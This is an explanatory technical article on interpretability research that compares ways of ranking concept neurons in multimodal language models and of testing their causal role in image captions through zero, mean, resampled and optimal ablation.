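# Testing whether concept neurons cause a multimodal model's image description: top-ranked against random neurons

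## How a model turns an image into a caption, and what the test compares

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text. When asked to describe a photograph, it produces a caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using several hundred thousand small units called neurons. Some neurons become active when the photograph shows a particular thing, such as a horse, and seem to make the matching word more likely. Researchers can score every neuron for a concept and pick out the highest scorers, but a high score doesn't establish that a neuron helps cause the description. To test this, researchers usually disable or disturb the top-ranked neurons, do the same to randomly drawn neurons, and compare how the output changes.

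Following one image through the model helps show what such a test affects. Suppose the model captions a photograph "a horse in a field".

### From the image to the next word

The standard design joins an image encoder to a language model through a projector, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). The image encoder is a neural network that divides the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. Many neuron studies use LLaVA, an open model. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) examined a version whose encoder takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 256 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The horse might fill forty of those patches, and grass and sky the rest.

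The language model works with longer vectors, of 5,120 numbers in this case, so the projector has to convert the patch vectors first. In the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector is a single matrix. Multiplying a patch vector by this matrix gives a vector of the same length as those that stand for words. The language model then handles picture and text alike. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gives the same account of the newer Qwen2.5-VL, where patch vectors enter the context like the vector of any other token. The input for the horse photograph is therefore a sequence of 256 patch vectors, together with the vectors for the request (Pan and colleagues used "Describe the image in few words.") and for any part of the caption already written.

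Model designs differ in ways that affect how a concept can be traced to a neuron. InstructBLIP, another model in Pan and colleagues' study, condenses its 256 patch vectors to 32 before projecting them, so a vector no longer corresponds to one spot in the picture. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also takes features from three levels of the image encoder and adds them to the running vectors in the first three layers of the language model, so information about the horse enters at several depths.

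The language model itself is a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at the position of the word "a", just before "horse", it can bring in information from the patches where the horse is. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. If h^l is the residual stream after layer l, a^l the attention output and m^l the feed-forward output, the bookkeeping is simple addition:

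h^l = h^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

After the last layer the model multiplies the final residual vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, a step that *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes out in full:

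p(t) = exp(logit_t) / Σ_k exp(logit_k)

Suppose only three tokens could follow "a", with logits of 9 for "horse", 7 for "cow" and 6 for "dog". Their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Pan and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. It would append "horse", run again to get "in", and continue until the caption ends.

It is not obvious where along this path the model turns a pattern of pixels into a word such as "horse". To find out, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model whose image encoder, BEIT, was trained only on images and whose language model, GPT-J, was trained only on text. A single linear layer connected the two, a design introduced in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). The researchers took the vectors this layer produced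 for 1,000 images and found the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each vector. They then measured how well those tokens fitted the image using CLIPScore, a measure of agreement between image and text. The tokens scored 19.17, no better than the 19.22 for tokens nearest to random vectors, while the model's own captions scored 23.62. The researchers concluded that the translation from image to word takes place inside the language model.

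Later work suggests that this conclusion is too strong, at least as a general claim. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image vectors with the vectors that words have in the middle of a sentence, several layers into the model, instead of with isolated vocabulary entries. Across 15 models and all the layers studied, an automated judge found 68 percent of the image vectors interpretable with this method, compared with 32 percent when looking up the nearest vocabulary entries and 24 percent when applying the unembedding matrix. Even at the input, the projected vectors resembled word vectors from the middle layers. The projector may therefore already deliver something close to "horse", in a form that a vocabulary lookup misses. If so, a neuron in a middle layer might be strengthening or passing on a concept that was already present, rather than translating the image into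 the word, even if disabling the neuron removed the word.

### What a neuron is

The neurons in question sit in the feed-forward part of each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, that part computes

m = W_out σ(W_in h)

Here h is the vector coming in from the residual stream. The matrix W_in turns it into a longer list of numbers. In GPT-J, h has 4,096 numbers and the longer list has 16,384. The function σ then acts on each number in the list separately. In GPT-J it leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero. The matrix W_out turns the list back into a vector of the original length, which is then added to the residual stream.

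A neuron is one entry of the long list σ(W_in h) together with the weights in W_out that this entry multiplies. The entry is the neuron's activation, written o_i for neuron i. It changes with the image and with the token position. The weights are its output row, w_i, and they stay the same after training. (As the formula stands, with vectors written as columns, they form a column of W_out; the papers say "row", and the name has stuck.) The feed-forward output is the sum of what all the neurons add:

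m = o_1 w_1 + o_2 w_2 + … + o_n w_n

It makes sense to interfere with a single neuron because the layer's output is this sum. Setting o_i to zero removes exactly one term from that output, though the change can then spread through every later layer.

Pan and colleagues label neurons by layer and position, so L20.U188 is neuron 188 in layer 20. GPT-J has about 459,000 neurons across 28 layers.

An output row has the same length as the residual stream, so multiplying it by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it scores highest. For unit 2019 in layer 14 of GPT-J, Schwettmann and colleagues obtained "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Their project page lists "swimming", "fishes" and "Aqua" for unit 9058 in layer 12, which is most active on image regions that contain water. In LLaVA, Pan and colleagues found "church" and the German "Kirche" for L31.U9192. These lists are suggestive,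 but they assume that a vector from any layer can be decoded as if it came from the final one, which Schwettmann and colleagues themselves call a simplifying assumption. A neuron in layer 14 of 28 is only halfway through the model, and later layers can amplify its output, put it to another use or cancel it.

### Why a match with the concept leaves the cause open

Researchers were looking for units that match a concept before these captioning models existed. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with texts. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. The researchers found such units by generating inputs that activate a neuron as strongly as possible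 and by searching a dataset for the images that activate it most. They found no San Francisco neuron, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in the city, and they suspected that the information was spread over many units. CLIP does not write captions, so nobody could test whether these neurons caused one.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether high-scoring neurons pick out objects in an image. They laid each neuron's activations over the image as a heat map, kept the top 5 percent, and compared the resulting region with outlines of the objects from a labelled dataset. In all 12 object categories they tried, the high-scoring neurons picked out the object better than random neurons from the same layers did. Because a neuron can reliably detect an object without affecting the caption, the researchers ran a separate experiment to test for that effect.

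Even if neuron L20.U188 is active on every horse photograph in a collection, its activations alone can't show whether it causes the model to write "horse". It could be responding to grass or saddles, which horse photographs tend to share. Its output row could point in a direction that later layers don't use. Or it could make "horse" more likely, but alongside so many other neurons doing the same that the caption would be identical without it.

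High activity alone is an even poorer guide. As a baseline, Pan and colleagues picked the neurons with the highest activations while LLaVA was describing a snow-covered church. The top tokens for the first neuron, L39.U212, were the digit 1, a hyphen, a line break and an opening bracket. Nothing connects this neuron to churches, though it presumably helps produce text.

An intervention addresses the question more directly. The researcher changes the chosen neurons, keeps the image, the request and everything else in the model fixed, and lets the rest of the computation run. With greedy decoding, the model should give the same caption each time for the same input, so a different caption must come from the change. But this shows only that the output depends on those neurons in that run. Enough damage to almost any part of a network will alter its output. To say something about horses in particular,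 the researcher needs a comparison, and the result will depend on how the test is designed.

### The four choices

**How to rank the neurons.** The model has produced "a" and is about to produce "horse", which is the target token, the word for which the researcher ranks neurons. Each neuron gets a score for that token. The score comes either from a gradient, which estimates how much the logit of "horse" would change with the neuron's activation, or from the activation and the direct effect of the neuron's output row on that logit. The researcher sorts the scores across all layers and keeps, for example, the top five or the top thousand. The list applies only to that word in that caption, and the same procedure gives another list when the model is about to produce "field". Schwettmann and colleagues ranked neurons only for the first noun of each caption (here, "horse"). Pan and colleagues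 ranked them for every noun, using the first token of any noun that had several.

One way to disturb a neuron is ablation, which replaces its activation with zero, an average, or its value on some other input. Another is noise perturbation, which adds random numbers to the activation or to the output weights. In the three-token example, suppose that a top-ranked neuron has an activation of 2 and that its output row adds 1.5 to the logit of "horse" per unit of activation. The neuron then contributes 3 of the 9 points. If its activation is set to zero and nothing else changes, the logit of "horse" falls to 6. The probability of "horse" drops from 84 to 21 percent, that of "cow" rises to 58 percent, and the caption begins "a cow". Real cases are more complicated because an output row that favours "horse" probably raises the logit of "cow" somewhat as well, and because removing the activation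 also changes what later layers compute.

For comparison, the researcher then sets randomly drawn neurons to zero. Disabling a random neuron that contributed 0.02 to the logit of "horse" would leave the probability at 84 percent. The simplest rule is to draw as many random neurons as there are top-ranked ones, to check whether disabling any five neurons would have had the same effect. Schwettmann and colleagues also drew their random neurons from the same layers as the top-ranked ones. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), which ranks neurons for whole tasks such as captioning or reading text in images, uses random sets of equal size and averages the result over ten draws. Sets of equal size can still differ in other ways. Many random neurons will already be close to zero on the horse photograph, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing, whatever their function.

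There are two ways to measure the effect of ablating neurons. One is to record the probability of "horse" at the point where the model would have produced it. Schwettmann and colleagues did this and found that ablating top-scoring neurons cut the probability of the target token by 80 percent on average, while ablating the same number of random neurons left it largely unaffected. The other is to let the model write a new caption and read it. If the new caption is "a cow in a field", the horse has gone and the field has stayed, as one would expect if the neurons had to do with horses. If it is "field field field the the", the probability of "horse" may have fallen just as far, but the model has also lost its ability to write a sentence. Measuring only the probability of "horse" would score these two outcomes alike.

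## How neurons are ranked for a concept

The most direct way to rank neurons for "horse" would be to set each one to zero in turn and record how far the logit of "horse" falls. In GPT-J that would take about 459,000 runs of the model for one word of one caption, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from one run or a few. *NEAT* (2025), which looks for neurons that represent a concept in text-only models, reports that earlier methods need one run per neuron for each example, while its own method needs only as many runs as there are neurons. Most scores for captioning models take even less computation, but each relies on an approximation, and the approximations give high ranks to different neurons.

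### Activation times gradient

Take one neuron at one token position and hold everything before it fixed. The logit y of the target token is then a function of that neuron's activation o_i, and setting the neuron to zero would lower the logit by y(o_i) − y(0). The gradient ∂y/∂o_i is the slope of this function at the neuron's actual activation. If the function were a straight line with that slope, its value at zero would be

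y(0) ≈ y(o_i) − o_i · ∂y/∂o_i

Rearranging gives the attribution score, which is a first-order estimate of what the logit would lose:

g_i = o_i · ∂y/∂o_i ≈ y(o_i) − y(0)

Schwettmann and colleagues, who used this score, call it "a rough heuristic". It is fast to compute because one backward pass yields the gradient for every neuron at every position. It can be inaccurate because the model's output does not change linearly with a neuron's activation. The gradient describes the effect of a small change in activation, whereas ablation sets the activation to zero.

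The definition is also ambiguous. Schwettmann and colleagues call the quantity Z in their formula the "pre-activation output", which suggests the value before the function σ acts on it. This hardly matters when Z is large and positive. Suppose each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit. At Z = 3, the neuron adds 3.00, and Z times its gradient is 3.04. At Z = −1, the activation is −0.16, so the neuron lowers the logit slightly, but Z times its gradient is +0.08, which has the wrong sign. Rankings based on the values before and after σ should agree better at the top, where most neurons are probably strongly active, than further down.

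Schwettmann and colleagues give GPT-J 196 patch vectors followed by the words "A picture of". They score each neuron separately at each patch, so the same neuron can appear several times in the ranking. For one of their example images, L8.U14504, whose top tokens include "upstairs", "homeowners" and "apartments", appears five times in the top twenty. The scores are small, and the highest in their examples is 0.0214. Taken at face value, this means that zeroing the top-ranked neuron at that patch would lower the logit by about 0.02. Changing a caption by ablating such neurons will probably require ablating many of them.

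A neuron can also have a high attribution score without being connected to the concept, because the score estimates only its effect on the logit of a word such as "horse". Schwettmann and colleagues call a neuron interpretable if at least seven of its ten top tokens are English words of three letters or more, and only half of the high-scoring neurons pass. L9.U15864, whose top tokens include "lihood" and "Advertisements", is among the top twenty for five of their seven example images, including images where the other top neurons relate to houses, tennis and rivers. Perhaps it helps the model produce a noun of any kind at that point in the caption.

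### The direct effect on the target word

Pan and colleagues wanted a score that needs no gradient. They start from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the last token position, where the model chooses the next word, the final residual vector is the starting vector plus everything the L layers have added:

h^L = h^0 + Σ_l (a^l + m^l)

Let u_t be the row of the unembedding matrix for token t. Multiplying both sides by u_t gives the logit of t, and each feed-forward output m^l is itself a sum over neurons, so

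logit_t = u_t·h^0 + Σ_l u_t·a^l + Σ_l Σ_i o_i^l (u_t·w_i^l)

Each neuron has exactly one term in the last sum. This term is its contribution score:

s_i = o_i (u_t·w_i)

A single forward pass gives all the activations. The product u_t·w_i, which is the direct effect of one unit of activation on the target token, depends only on the weights.

Pan and colleagues' derivation omits the attention terms u_t·a^l, although attention may bring much of the information about the horse to the last position and add some of it directly to the logit. It also omits layer normalisation, which rescales the residual vector before the unembedding matrix is applied. In LLaMA 2, the language model inside the LLaVA version they studied, this step divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The division doesn't change the neurons' order because it is the same for all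 neurons in a run, but the learned weights can, because they scale some entries more than others.

The largest omission is a neuron's effect on later layers. When a neuron in layer 7 adds its output to the residual stream, every later layer receives that output as part of its input. Any resulting change in later neurons or in attention appears in their terms of the sum, not in the layer 7 neuron's term.

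### Two neurons that change places

Suppose neuron A sits in an early layer and neuron B in a later one, both at the last token position. A has an activation of 2 and adds 0.1 to the logit of "horse" per unit of activation. B adds 1 per unit, and its activation is 1.5 times A's activation minus 1, or zero if that is negative. B's activation is therefore 2, and together the two neurons add 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 to the logit.

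| | Neuron A (early) | Neuron B (late) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Direct effect per unit | 0.1 | 1 |
| Contribution score | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gradient | 0.1 + 1.5 × 1 = 1.6 | 1 |
| Attribution score | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Actual loss if set to zero | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The contribution score ranks B far above A, because B does nearly all the direct writing. The attribution score ranks A first, because the gradient includes A's effect through B. Ablation gives the same order as the attribution score, because removing A also reduces B to zero and the whole 2.2 is lost. But the attribution score overstates this loss by almost half. It is calculated as if B kept falling at a constant rate until A reached zero, but B reaches zero when A is still at two thirds of its original value.

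The contribution scores add up to 2.2, the total that the two neurons supply. The attribution scores add up to 5.2 because they include B's output twice, once for B and once for A. A researcher looking for the neurons that write "horse" into the residual stream has reason to prefer the contribution score. The attribution score is better for predicting the result of an ablation in this example.

Integrated gradients, a method that Schwettmann and colleagues mention as related to their own, reduces the error by averaging the slope along the path from zero to the actual activation. For A, the slope is 0.1 over the first third of the path and 1.6 over the rest, so the average is 1.1. Multiplying this by the activation of 2 gives the correct 2.2. The method requires a separate gradient computation for each step along the path.

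The plain gradient can also underestimate a neuron's effect. When attention already puts almost all its weight on one patch, a small change in a neuron hardly affects that weight, so the slope is close to zero, even though removing the neuron completely might shift the attention elsewhere. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the attribution and contribution scores have to agree only for neurons in the last layer at the last position, because no later layer can carry an indirect effect.

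### Ranking by activation alone

The simplest ranking, Pan and colleagues' baseline, uses only the activation o_i at the last token. It doesn't use a target token, so at a given position it would give the same list for "horse" and "cow". *From Heads to Neurons* adds that a highly active neuron may respond to several unrelated things, make the right word less likely, or write information that attention later filters out.

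Activations are more informative when researchers compare them across many inputs. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) selects neurons that are consistently active on inference tasks in text-only and vision-language models. A neuron counts as active if it produces a change above a set threshold. To check what a neuron does, the researchers then amplify it and look at the tokens the model generates. The selection still depends on when a neuron is active, though, and a neuron that fires whenever the task appears could be tracking the format of the question.

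### Comparing activations with the object painted out

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, edited images to screen out neurons that respond to the background, such as grass, and not to the object, such as a horse. They used MiniGPT-4, which combines an image encoder with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and photographs from COCO, a dataset that marks where each object is.

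In the first stage, the researchers compare an image of a horse with a copy in which inpainting software has removed the horse and filled the gap from the surroundings. They run both versions through the model and, for each neuron at each image patch, subtract the activation without the horse from the activation with it. They keep a neuron if this difference exceeds a threshold on at least one patch.

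In the second stage, they prompt the model with "The image shows a" and check that it names the object. They then multiply each remaining neuron's activation by the gradient of the object word's logit, and keep the neurons whose product exceeds a second threshold. This product has the same form as the attribution score, so their method differs from Schwettmann and colleagues' mainly in its first filter.

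For one horse photograph, the thresholds were 1.0 for the difference in activation and 0.0007 for the gradient product. A grass neuron with an activation of 3.0 before the edit and 2.9 after it would fail the first stage. A brown-fur neuron whose activation fell from 1.8 to 0.2 would pass, but the second stage would remove it if its gradient product were 0.0001. A neuron whose activation fell from 2.2 to 0.3 and whose gradient product was 0.0009 would make the final list.

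Sato and Takagi set both thresholds by hand for each image. In the examples they list, the first ranges from 0.8 for an umbrella to 2.5 for a banana, and the second from 0 for an aeroplane to 0.002 for a snowboard and for scissors. These choices affect how many neurons are selected. When the second threshold is zero, any neuron with a positive product passes it. The method also works only on pictures where the caption names the object before the edit but not after it, and where the edit removes nothing else of interest. This left 90 images, three for each of 30 objects. In these images the model depends on seeing the object, so the results may not apply to pictures where it could guess the object from its surroundings, such as a horse from a saddle and a stable.

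### NAM and later methods

*Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proposes a method called NAM for models that produce images as well as text. For text, NAM starts with the same product as Pan and colleagues' contribution score, o_i (u_t·w_i). It then applies a one-concept rule, which sets a neuron's score for the target word to zero if the neuron contributes more to some other word. For example, a neuron that contributes more to "cow" than to "horse" scores zero for "horse".

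Fang and colleagues recognised that this score misses indirect effects. To catch some of them without computing gradients, they bring in the activation as a second indicator. They turn both quantities into shares over all neurons with a softmax and take the larger share:

ŝ_i = max( exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), exp(o_i) / Σ_j exp(o_j) )

A neuron can therefore rank highly either by writing the target word directly or by being unusually active. Being unusually active doesn't involve the target word, so the problem with ranking by activation alone returns. The exponential makes this worse, because a neuron whose activation is 6 higher than another's gets an activation share about 400 times as large. Fang and colleagues report that the combined score worked better in their experiments than either part separately, but the argument for using activation as a stand-in for indirect influence is still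 heuristic.

When the model draws a horse instead of writing the word, there is no target token. The researchers use a segmentation model to find the horse in the generated picture, estimate how much each entry of the final residual vector matters for that region, and use these weights R in place of u_t. A neuron's score is then o_i (w_i·R). The neurons selected for drawing a concept usually differ from those selected for writing its name, so each type of output needs its own ranking.

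More recent work looks beyond neurons in isolation. Pan and colleagues had named this as a limitation of their own study, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took up attribution to multiple neurons. *From Heads to Neurons* links neurons to attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The researchers first replace the output of each head with the average of the other heads in its layer and measure how much the model's performance on a task drops. They keep the heads that matter most, compute every neuron's contribution score c_i with and without each of these heads, and count only decreases:

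I_i = Σ_h weight_h · average of max(0, c_i − c_i without head h)

The weights are larger for heads whose replacement did more damage. The score therefore includes an intervention on the heads, but not on the neurons it ranks. Replacing a head changes only what the model computes after that head, so a neuron in a layer below all the selected heads scores exactly zero, regardless of its effect on the caption.

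For captioning, the target in this method is a weighted average of the unembedding vectors of all the words in a reference caption, with more weight on rare words. Ranking neurons for the concept "horse" would require replacing that average with the vector for "horse". The researchers rank neurons on one set of images and test them on another, so quirks of a particular image can't make the ranking look better than it is. This split would work unchanged for a single concept.

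### Different positions and different layers

Schwettmann and colleagues score neurons at the image patches, and Pan and colleagues score them at the last token. The position affects what each score measures. A neuron active at a patch can affect the next word only if attention in a later layer carries its effect to the last position. The gradient includes that route, but the contribution score doesn't. Pan and colleagues derive the contribution score from a sum that contains only terms from the last position. Applying the formula at an image patch gives the neuron's direct effect on whatever token the model would predict right after that patch.

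Comparisons between methods have not always accounted for this difference. When Pan and colleagues tested Schwettmann and colleagues' score, they used each neuron's highest value over all patches. Sato and Takagi averaged the same score over the image positions, which disadvantages a neuron for a small object in one corner. They also averaged Pan and colleagues' score this way, although it was designed for the last token. The same name therefore refers to several rankings, which favour different parts of the model.

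| Study | Model | Ranking | Position | Where the top neurons lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | GPT-J with BEIT | Attribution score | Each patch | Mostly layers 5 to 10 of 28 |
| Pan and colleagues | LLaVA, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 | Contribution score | Last token | Higher layers |
| Sato and Takagi | MiniGPT-4 | Attribution score | Average over image positions | Early layers |
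| Sato and Takagi | MiniGPT-4 | Contribution score | Average over image positions | Heavily concentrated in the final layer |
| Sato and Takagi | MiniGPT-4 | Two-stage filter | At least one image position | Middle to late layers |

The last three rows are the most useful because they use the same model and images and differ only in the ranking. The formulas explain part of the pattern. A neuron at an image position can affect the caption only through attention in later layers. Early-layer neurons have many such layers after them, but final-layer neurons have none, so their gradient at image positions is exactly zero and the attribution score can never select them. The contribution score doesn't have this limit, and Sato and Takagi's version picked mainly final-layer neurons.

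These neurons can't influence the caption from an image position, because their output enters the residual stream after the last attention step and the model doesn't predict caption words from image positions. Sato and Takagi later added their noise at the image positions, so the noise on these neurons could not have changed the caption. The weak effect they found for Pan and colleagues' neurons is therefore poor evidence against the original ranking at the last token.

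The lists can have entirely different top neurons even for the same word in the same picture. For "church" in LLaVA, Pan and colleagues' top three neurons were L31.U9192, L34.U8761 and L39.U9669, with top tokens such as "church", "religious" and "Bishop". Schwettmann and colleagues' score gave L24.U10906, L9.U4426 and L20.U3864, whose top tokens include "pill", "bird" and "backwards". Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is more precise. They also compared each concept with the top ten tokens of its neurons using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. In LLaVA, the BERTScore was 0.794 for neurons ranked by contribution score, 0.652 for those ranked by attribution score and 0.236 for those ranked by activation alone.

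This comparison favours the contribution score by design. The score's second factor, u_t·w_i, is large exactly when a neuron's output row promotes the target token, so high-ranking neurons will tend to have that token or related ones among their top tokens. Neuron A in the example above would fail this check because it adds almost nothing to "horse" directly, yet removing it does more damage than removing neuron B.

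Fang and colleagues found something similar in a model called GILL. For the output "A girl is riding a horse," NAM's top neuron had "horses" and "horse" as its top tokens, while ranking by activation led to a neuron for "animals". They also ranked neurons by causal effect, which measures how a change in activation alters the output. The top neuron in that ranking had the tokens "vehicles", "trucks", "cars" and "boats". This is only one example, but it suggests that the neuron with the most fitting tokens need not have the largest effect.

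### Overlap across images and scores for related concepts

A neuron that represents horses should rank highly for many pictures of horses. Pan and colleagues took five images containing the same concept, listed the top 100 neurons for each, and measured the share that appeared on all five lists. With their own score, the share was over 20 percent in LLaVA and mostly over 40 percent in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. With the attribution score, it was mainly below 10 percent in LLaVA, 30 percent in InstructBLIP and 20 percent in mPLUG-Owl2. Five random lists of 100 from several hundred thousand neurons would almost never share a single neuron, so both methods find neurons that recur across images of the same concept.

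The gap between the methods is harder to interpret, because some of the contribution score's greater stability comes from its formula. The factor u_t·w_i depends only on the weights and the word, so it is the same for every image, and a neuron with a large value will return to the list whenever it is reasonably active. The gradient in the attribution score depends on the whole state of the model and changes from image to image. The same caution applies to another check, in which Pan and colleagues shuffled the order of the image patches and found that more of their top neurons stayed the same.

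To measure specificity, Pan and colleagues took the top neuron for each image and compared its contribution scores for related and random concepts. With one concept of each kind, the average scores for related and random concepts were 3.549 and 0.018 in LLaVA, 2.504 and 0.005 in InstructBLIP, and 1.949 and 0.002 in mPLUG-Owl2. The related concepts were the tokens to which the neuron itself gives the highest probability, and the random ones came from the vocabulary. Almost any active neuron would therefore show a gap of this kind, including one with no part in the caption.

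The figures for larger sets provide less new information than they appear to. With 50 related concepts, the average in LLaVA was 0.467, one fifth of the 2.333 for ten concepts, and the ratio is the same in the other two models. This ratio would result if only ten concepts had non-zero scores and the sum were divided by 50.

Schwettmann and colleagues' check of selectivity is less circular, because it compares activations on different pictures. They chose ten classes from the ImageNet image collection and, for each class, took the 20 interpretable neurons that most often ranked in the top 100. On new images, these neurons were more active for their own class than for the others, so the method is unlikely to be just selecting neurons that respond to any picture.

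None of these checks intervenes on the neurons. Shuffling patches or switching pictures changes the input, and the related-against-random comparison changes nothing. Suppose that a third neuron, in a layer after B, subtracted 2 from the logit of "horse" whenever B was active. B would keep its contribution score of 2, appear on the list for every horse photograph, and score far higher for "horse" than for a random word. But setting B to zero would also stop the third neuron's subtraction, leaving the logit of "horse" unchanged.

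## Removing neurons: zeroed, averaged and swapped activations

Ablation removes a neuron by replacing its activation with another number. In zero ablation, that number is 0. In mean ablation, it is the neuron's average activation over a set of reference images. In resample ablation, it is the neuron's activation when the model runs on a different image.

These methods remove different things. A neuron's activation on image x is its usual level plus a deviation particular to that image:

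o_i(x) = ō_i + d_i(x)

Zero ablation removes both a neuron's usual activation level and the image's deviation from that level, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes this difference for attention heads. Resample ablation also keeps the usual level, but it replaces the image's deviation with another image's.

### Two neurons under each kind of ablation

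Suppose neurons C and D each add 1 to the logit of "horse" per unit of activation and affect no other word. C has an activation of 5 on every image. D has an activation of 2 on photographs of horses and 0 on everything else. One reference image in twenty shows a horse, so D's mean activation over the reference images is 0.1.

| Replacement value | Loss in the logit of "horse" from C | Loss from D |
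|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 |
| Mean over the reference images | 0 | 1.9 |
| Value from a photograph of a kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Value from another photograph of a horse | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier three-token example, where "horse" starts with a probability of 84 percent, zeroing C would cut that to 4 percent and zeroing D would cut it to 42 percent. Zeroing therefore ranks C as more important than D, even though C can't carry the information that there is a horse in the picture, because its activation is the same for a kitchen. C adds a constant amount to the "horse" logit, and the model's other logits are calibrated to that amount. Mean ablation leaves C's activation unchanged, while its effect on D is nearly as large as that of zeroing.

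Zero ablation therefore measures how much the output depends on the neuron's full activation, while mean ablation measures how much it depends on the difference between that activation and its average. A swap measures the effect of the difference in activation between two particular images, so the result depends on the choice of second image. Mean ablation likewise depends on the choice of reference images. If a researcher averages only over photographs of horses, D's mean is 2 and mean ablation removes nothing.

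Whether zero is an unusual value depends on the neuron. The function σ in GPT-J never returns less than about −0.17, and a neuron that responds to few images will be near zero most of the time. Zero is the normal state for D, but for C it is a value that the later layers never received in training.

Swapping also requires choosing which positions to copy activations between. GPT-J receives the same number of patch vectors for every image, so a researcher can copy activations patch by patch, but the patch that shows the horse's head in one photograph may show a ceiling lamp in the other. An edited copy of the same photograph would match more closely, such as those from which Sato and Takagi removed the object. Taking values from an input that differs only in the relevant respect is called counterfactual ablation.

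### Lost information and false information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing a neuron's activation can disrupt a model. The replacement deletes the information the neuron carried about the input. It can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

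They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the classifier could do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original output (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), would be log 2, or about 0.69. Swapping in the component's value from the other input removes the same information, but it makes the classifier put all its probability on the wrong label, so the loss is infinite. In a captioning model, a swap from the kitchen photograph could likewise lower the probability of "horse" by raising the probability of "kitchen".

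Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone, so they look for the replacement that does the least harm. Optimal ablation sets the component to the constant a* that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original ones, on average over the inputs of a task:

a* = argmin_a E_x [ loss( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the model's normal output, and M(x, a) is its output when the component has the value a. No method that picks its replacement independently of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's loss is an average of the losses for different constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any loss above that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing. The mean is the best constant when the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared error, but neither condition usually holds in a language model.

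They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a text-only model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated its 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. The last column below shows how well each method's ranking of the components agreed with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, in which they replaced the names in the sentence with other names.

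| Method | Average loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal loss was 11 percent of the loss from zeroing, 18 percent of that from resampling and 33 percent of that from mean ablation. If Li and Janson's interpretation is right, the replacement value caused most of the loss measured with the older methods in this experiment. Zeroing also produced the ranking that differed most from the others, as one would expect if some components resemble neuron C.

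They tested whole heads and blocks, each of which writes many numbers at once, so their figures may not apply to single neurons. They also acknowledge that optimal ablation's search for a harmless constant might activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. The best constant also depends on the choice of inputs. If all the inputs were horse photographs, the best constant for D would be 2, the value that signals a horse.

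Li and Janson argue that one can usually recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Almost any replacement therefore creates a state that the model would never reach by itself, even if the replacement is an ordinary value for that neuron. Mean and swapped values usually have this problem too, although they are closer than zero to what the neuron normally does.

### How often the choice changes the result

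Recent comparisons suggest that the choice of replacement often doesn't change the direction of a result, but it can change its size and sometimes the ranking of components. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a text-only model, that removed the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest attribution for a domain of tasks. Under counterfactual, mean and zero ablation, removing a domain's own neurons lowered its accuracy more than removing other domains' neurons did. Removing one domain's neurons lowered accuracy in that domain by 8.5 percentage points with zero ablation and 6.2 with mean ablation, and in other domains by an average of 0.7 and 0.6 points respectively. This is reassuring for tests that compare two sets of neurons, at least when the difference between the sets is large.

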